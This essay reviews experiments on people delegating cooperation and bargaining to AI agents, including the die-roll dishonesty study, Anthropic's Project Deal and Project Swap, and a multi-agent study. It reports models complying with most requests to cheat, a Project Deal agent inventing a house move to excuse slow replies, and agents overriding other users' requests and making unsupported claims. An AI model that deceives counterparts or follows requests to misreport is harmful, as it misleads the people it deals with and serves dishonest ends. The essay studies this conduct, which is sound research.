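The different results may come from the way the experimenters introduced the machine. Karpus and colleagues described an AI that was being developed to reason like people, while Dvorak and colleagues named a particular product. Dvorak and colleagues also had participants make decisions about humans and machines side by side, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently. Either way, the machine penalty probably has more than one cause. A principal could reduce mistrust by showing that her delegate is reliable, but people might still be tempted to exploit a reliable delegate.

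Dvorak and colleagues found no sign that people punished the principal for choosing to delegate. Participants were about as generous when the principal had handed the decision to ChatGPT as when chance had assigned the decision to ChatGPT. Tailoring ChatGPT to the principal's answers to seven questions about personality, such as whether she preferred fairness or efficiency, did not lead participants to treat it better, although they thought the tailored version matched her somewhat more closely.

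The penalty disappeared when participants didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, even though they expected others to delegate often. Participants used ChatGPT slightly more when they could do so secretly (41 per cent of decisions) than when the other side would know (38 per cent), perhaps because they foresaw the penalty.

### What reduces the penalty

If people cooperate less with machines because they see them as outsiders, signs of shared group membership should increase cooperation. Karpus and colleagues doubt this explanation. People usually cooperate less with human outsiders because they expect less cooperation from them, but participants in the Karpus study expected as much from AI as from humans. The lower trust in ChatGPT weakens this objection, at least for some machines.

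In De Melo and Terada (2019), *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, 945 people in Japan and the United States each played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a counterpart with a virtual face. They were told that either a person or an autonomous machine controlled the counterpart, but the same script was used in both cases. When the face looked as if it came from the other country, participants cooperated with humans 41 per cent of the time and with machines 34 per cent. When it looked as if it came from their own country, the gap disappeared.

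A familiar face seems to have raised cooperation with the machine only a little. Overall cooperation was about 37 per cent with familiar faces and 38 per cent with foreign ones, so the gap between cooperation with humans and with machines seems to have closed partly because people cooperated less with humans who looked like compatriots.

Emotional expressions had a stronger effect. Cooperative faces showed joy after both sides cooperated and regret after taking advantage of the participant, while competitive faces showed the reverse. Participants cooperated about 45 per cent of the time with the cooperative faces and 29 per cent with the competitive ones. Among foreign-looking faces that showed cooperative emotion, the difference between humans and machines was no longer statistically significant.

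How the machine behaves also matters, and the kindest behaviour doesn't seem to work best. In Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 1,152 people played prisoner's dilemmas with other people or with language-model agents. They played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before each choice. Participants knew whether their partners were machines. Some agents had instructions to help their human partner, some to serve only themselves, and some to balance their own interest against the common one, favouring their own slightly.

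Only the last group of agents, which Wang and colleagues call fair, drew as much cooperation as human partners did. The purely helpful agents almost always cooperated but got less in return, as we would expect if people take advantage of a machine they can rely on to cooperate. Fair agents sometimes broke a promise to cooperate, and Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most with agents that did this occasionally. However, they assigned the agents' personalities rather than the number of broken promises, so the broken promises may not have caused the difference.

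Participants who played with fair agents also believed that most other participants were cooperating with the agents, and this belief predicted their own cooperation better than anything else in the survey. They agreed to cooperate with fair agents more often than with human partners, but they also broke those agreements more often.

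## What changes when the machine has discretion over how to bargain?

Unlike the programmers in the experiments by de Melo and colleagues, a principal with a language-model agent can ask for a harsh result without spelling out the moves that produce it. Her result may also depend on how well the model bargains, which didn't matter when agents only carried out rules.

### Asking for a result without describing it

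In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people ask for more dishonesty when they can ask for it vaguely. Participants privately observed ten die rolls and reported the results, earning one cent for a reported one, two cents for a two, and so on up to six cents for a six. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine to report them.

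Principals who used explicit rules entered the number the machine should report for each possible die roll. Those who used training data picked one of three sets of example reports: one accurate, one sometimes inflated and one always six. Those who set a broad goal turned a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a later experiment, principals wrote instructions in ordinary language.

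| How the participant reported | Share who were honest or asked for honesty |
|---|---|
| Personally, without a machine | 95% |
| Explicit rules | 75% |
| Training data | 50% |
| Broad goal | 15% |
| Written instructions | 75% |

The figure for written instructions comes from 390 principals, who classified their own requests to human and machine agents. Outside readers judged fewer of the requests honest, only 60 per cent. The other figures come from an experiment with 597 people. A repeat with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, produced nearly the same results.

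The 15 per cent figure depends partly on a strict definition of honesty. Köbis and colleagues counted principals as honest only if they chose the most accurate setting on the dial, so even one notch towards profit counted as partial cheating. But the main findings held when the team compared the reported numbers instead.

Written instructions produced far more honesty than the dial, even though both let a principal be vague. Perhaps the dial made cheating easier because a principal could turn it towards profit without putting a request into words, whereas a principal writing instructions might recognise that she was asking for a lie.

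The result for explicit rules fits poorly with the idea that planning ahead improves behaviour. Principals who set these rules filled in a table much like the one that made responders firmer about fairness in the experiments by de Melo and colleagues, yet they were less honest than people who reported their own rolls. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this. Planning had little room to improve honesty, since 95 per cent of people were honest without a machine, but that doesn't explain why honesty fell by 20 percentage points.

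The machines also did what principals asked more reliably than people did. When principals asked for full cheating, about half the human agents refused, despite a financial incentive to comply. In Köbis and colleagues' tests of four language models, Llama 3.3 complied with 79 per cent of such requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent. The most effective safeguard was a sentence explicitly prohibiting misreporting, placed at the end of the principal's instructions. All four models were released in 2023 or 2024, so newer agents may behave differently.

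The die-roll evidence bears on bargaining only indirectly, because a die roll has a true answer and involves no other party. In bargaining, a high asking price or a low offer can be selfish without being dishonest. And because nobody could reject a die report, principals had no reason to moderate their requests for fear of losing a deal.

The die experiments overlap most closely with bargaining when it involves bluffing. A seller's agent told to get the highest price might invent a rival buyer, and the seller could profit from the lie without having asked for it. The experiments give some reason to worry about this, but they don't show that people who set vague goals for a bargaining agent make lower offers or refuse more often.

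### Does it matter who writes the instructions?

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for buyer and seller agents, which then negotiated on their behalf, and compared the results with negotiations between humans in the same setting. According to notes on a talk about the paper, the task was buying or selling cars.

Imas and colleagues found that outcomes varied, if anything, more when agents negotiated than when humans did, even though similar software might be expected to bargain in similar ways. They also matched agents with different counterparts. An agent that does well against one buyer may have met a generous one, so its instructions are a more likely explanation if it does well against many.

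The differences followed the identity and characteristics of the people who wrote the instructions. These mattered as much as the information or code that the agents shared, and often more. Delegating to software therefore did not remove the differences between human bargainers and may have widened them.

Some of this seems to be a difference in skill. The team calls the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's own objectives "machine fluency", according to Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), a blog post that reproduces the paper's summary. Fluency varied significantly, and principals' individual traits predicted it. The team suggests that this could become a new source of economic inequality.

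Traits could also affect outcomes by shaping what people want. A seller who dislikes conflict may ask for a friendly negotiation and knowingly accept a lower price. Another may want the highest price but give poor instructions. Both earn less, but only the second has a problem with fluency.

According to the talk notes, weak prompts set strict boundaries, such as a minimum or maximum price, while good ones gave the agent a rich set of instructions. A hidden limit puts no pressure on the other side, unlike the limit that Schelling's buyer makes known. It determines when the agent walks away but doesn't help it get a better price than the limit.

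An employer can motivate a human agent with incentives such as a commission, but these don't work on a language model. The prompt therefore has to serve as the contract, and where it leaves gaps, the model may follow tendencies from its training that the principal can't see. Imas and colleagues warn of "specification hazard", essentially the risk that instructions fail to capture what the principal wants. A principal can reduce this risk by testing different prompts before a real negotiation, which would be much harder with a human agent.

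### A market where the model mattered more

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), instructions mattered much less. In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, recruited 69 of its San Francisco employees to trade their own belongings in a market. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic used the answers to write instructions for the agents, which then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

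The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods. In a survey afterwards, 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market to compare models. Two of the four markets used only Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The people, their belongings and their instructions stayed the same, so the comparison was a fairly direct test of the model's effect.

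Sellers with Opus agents got $2.68 more for the same item than those with Haiku agents, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less than those with Haiku. These differences are substantial, since the median price was $12. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals on average. Anthropic cautions that the agents chose which deals to pursue, so the estimated price differences may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

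Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from one (unfair to one side) to seven (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Anthropic concluded that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. That may be right, but an average near four doesn't prove that people found each deal fair, because ratings of deals that favoured opposite sides would cancel out.

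The participants' overall rankings were less clear. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. This split could easily arise by chance, but 28 people are too few to rule out a moderate preference for the stronger model's results.

Telling the agent to be aggressive seemed to make little difference. Sellers who did so sold their items for about $6 more, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic accounted for asking prices, the remaining advantage was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who gave this instruction did not pay less, and sellers who gave it were not significantly more likely to sell.

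The agents could follow instructions about style. One employee asked his agent to play an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it kept up the act throughout. Some agents also added things nobody had asked for. While arranging for a colleague to spend a day with an employee's dog, one agent blamed its slow replies on a house move it had invented. The lie was harmless, but it shows that an agent with discretion can mislead a counterpart even when its principal hasn't told it to.

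Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) was a more controlled sequel that used books. Employees across six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books on their behalf. Participants also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how accurately the agents had inferred their tastes.

The agents ranked pairs of books in the same order as their principals 61 per cent of the time. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but guessing would get about 50 per cent. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

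Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than Project Deal's comparison of aggressive and friendly employees, who had chosen their own instructions, because this time Anthropic varied the instructions itself.

### Instructions or models?

Anthropic acknowledges that Project Deal's result is somewhat in tension with the work of Imas and colleagues. But the experiments varied different things, which could account for much of the disagreement.

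Suppose a skilled author's agent earns $3 more than an unskilled author's, and a strong model earns $5 more than a weak one. In a market with both models, the model matters more than the author. If everyone uses the strong model, only the $3 difference between authors remains. Project Deal deliberately mixed a strong model with a weaker one. The agents in the car market seem to have shared their code, so more of the variation in their results would come from their authors.

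The experiments also differ in whether they treat the asking price, one of the most important things a seller tells an agent, as part of the instructions. Anthropic controlled for asking prices to test whether an aggressive style helps when two sellers start from comparable prices, and it apparently doesn't help much. Imas and colleagues measured the full effect of who wrote the instructions, including any difference in the prices they set.

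Part of the $6 advantage in Project Deal may have come from aggressive sellers owning more valuable things, rather than from bold pricing. To find out, Anthropic would need to randomly assign different asking prices to the same item.

Claude's interview may have mattered even more. Participants in the car market wrote their own instructions, so an unskilled writer could leave out something important. In Project Deal, Claude asked everyone about prices and preferences, and Anthropic turned the answers into a prompt. This probably gave less fluent participants the kind of prompt that more fluent ones would have written themselves.

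The participants were unusual too. They were employees of an AI company who had volunteered for a market run by AI, so they probably knew more about instructing a model than most people do, and differed less from one another. They were also trading with colleagues, and one asked his agent to be nice because he didn't want a reputation as a haggler. An aggressive style might be more useful against strangers, or against a company's agent told to make no concessions.

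*Project Swap* removes only some of these problems. Anthropic chose how much to vary the instructions, and that variation may be smaller than the difference between instructions from a careful and a careless member of the public. The most informative next experiment would collect instructions from a broad sample of people and run each set on both strong and weak models. The gap in results between instruction writers would shrink if stronger models made up for poor instructions, but could grow if they followed poor instructions more faithfully.

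So far, the evidence that a better model helps more than a tougher tone is limited to agents that already have a sensible prompt and a target price. When people must write the whole prompt themselves, differences between them can matter a great deal.

### Letting the machine make the decision

The benefit of a good model also depends on whether the person it bargains for lets it act. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave 243 people three kinds of help from the same language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser suggested a move, which the participant could accept, change or ignore. A coach commented on a move the participant had proposed. A delegate made the move for the participant. Each participant played three games in random order, each with a different kind of help, and decided privately on every turn whether to use it.

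Players traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had different private values for the colours. On each turn, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green, and the others accepted or declined. If both accepted, chance decided which of them got the trade. Players kept whatever they gained over the starting value of their chips.

Forty-four per cent of participants chose the adviser as their favourite and only 19 per cent chose the delegate, yet the group's total gain rose significantly only when players had access to delegates. This doesn't prove that delegates were better than advisers, since one effect can pass a significance test while another of similar size narrowly misses it. But Zhu and colleagues also found a plausible reason why the difference could be real.

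The model's proposals created more joint value than the participants' own proposals in all three games. But with an adviser or coach, people often changed, overrode or ignored the model's ideas, and their trades moved back towards those people made without help. Zhu and colleagues call this a "human filter". The delegate was no more capable than the adviser, but its proposals reached the other players unchanged.

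Zhu and colleagues found weaker evidence that delegating helped the person who did it, and they call this evidence only suggestive. The benefit to other players seems larger. Counterparts who did not use the AI gained 21.6 per cent more when delegates were present, because the delegates offered better trades. But people chose whether to delegate, so this estimate is probably less reliable than the comparison between kinds of help, which the experimenters assigned.

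A gain like this is possible because one player may value red chips more and another green ones, so a clever proposal can make both better off. Dividing 20 lottery tickets offers no such opportunity, and neither does haggling over price in Project Deal, where an extra dollar for the seller on a given sale was a dollar less for the buyer. Keeping the choice to delegate private may also have helped the chip traders. Their counterparts saw no AI label, and players with that label received worse terms in the three-way bargain.

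The chip game was also unusually favourable to delegation because the experimenters assigned each player's values. An agent given those values doesn't have to guess what its principal wants, so human judgement has little to add. In Project Deal, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. He would almost certainly have stopped the purchase if he could have reviewed it. Preferring an adviser to a delegate may therefore be sensible in a market for used goods, even if it is a mistake in the chip game.

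Groups don't always benefit when everybody has a delegate, either. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to share resources, such as a budget or a group food order, on behalf of different simulated users. In all four settings, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. The study compared separate agents with a single shared agent, not with people bargaining for themselves, so its result is compatible with the one from the chip game. Separate delegates could improve on human bargaining and still do worse than one agent that knows what everybody wants.
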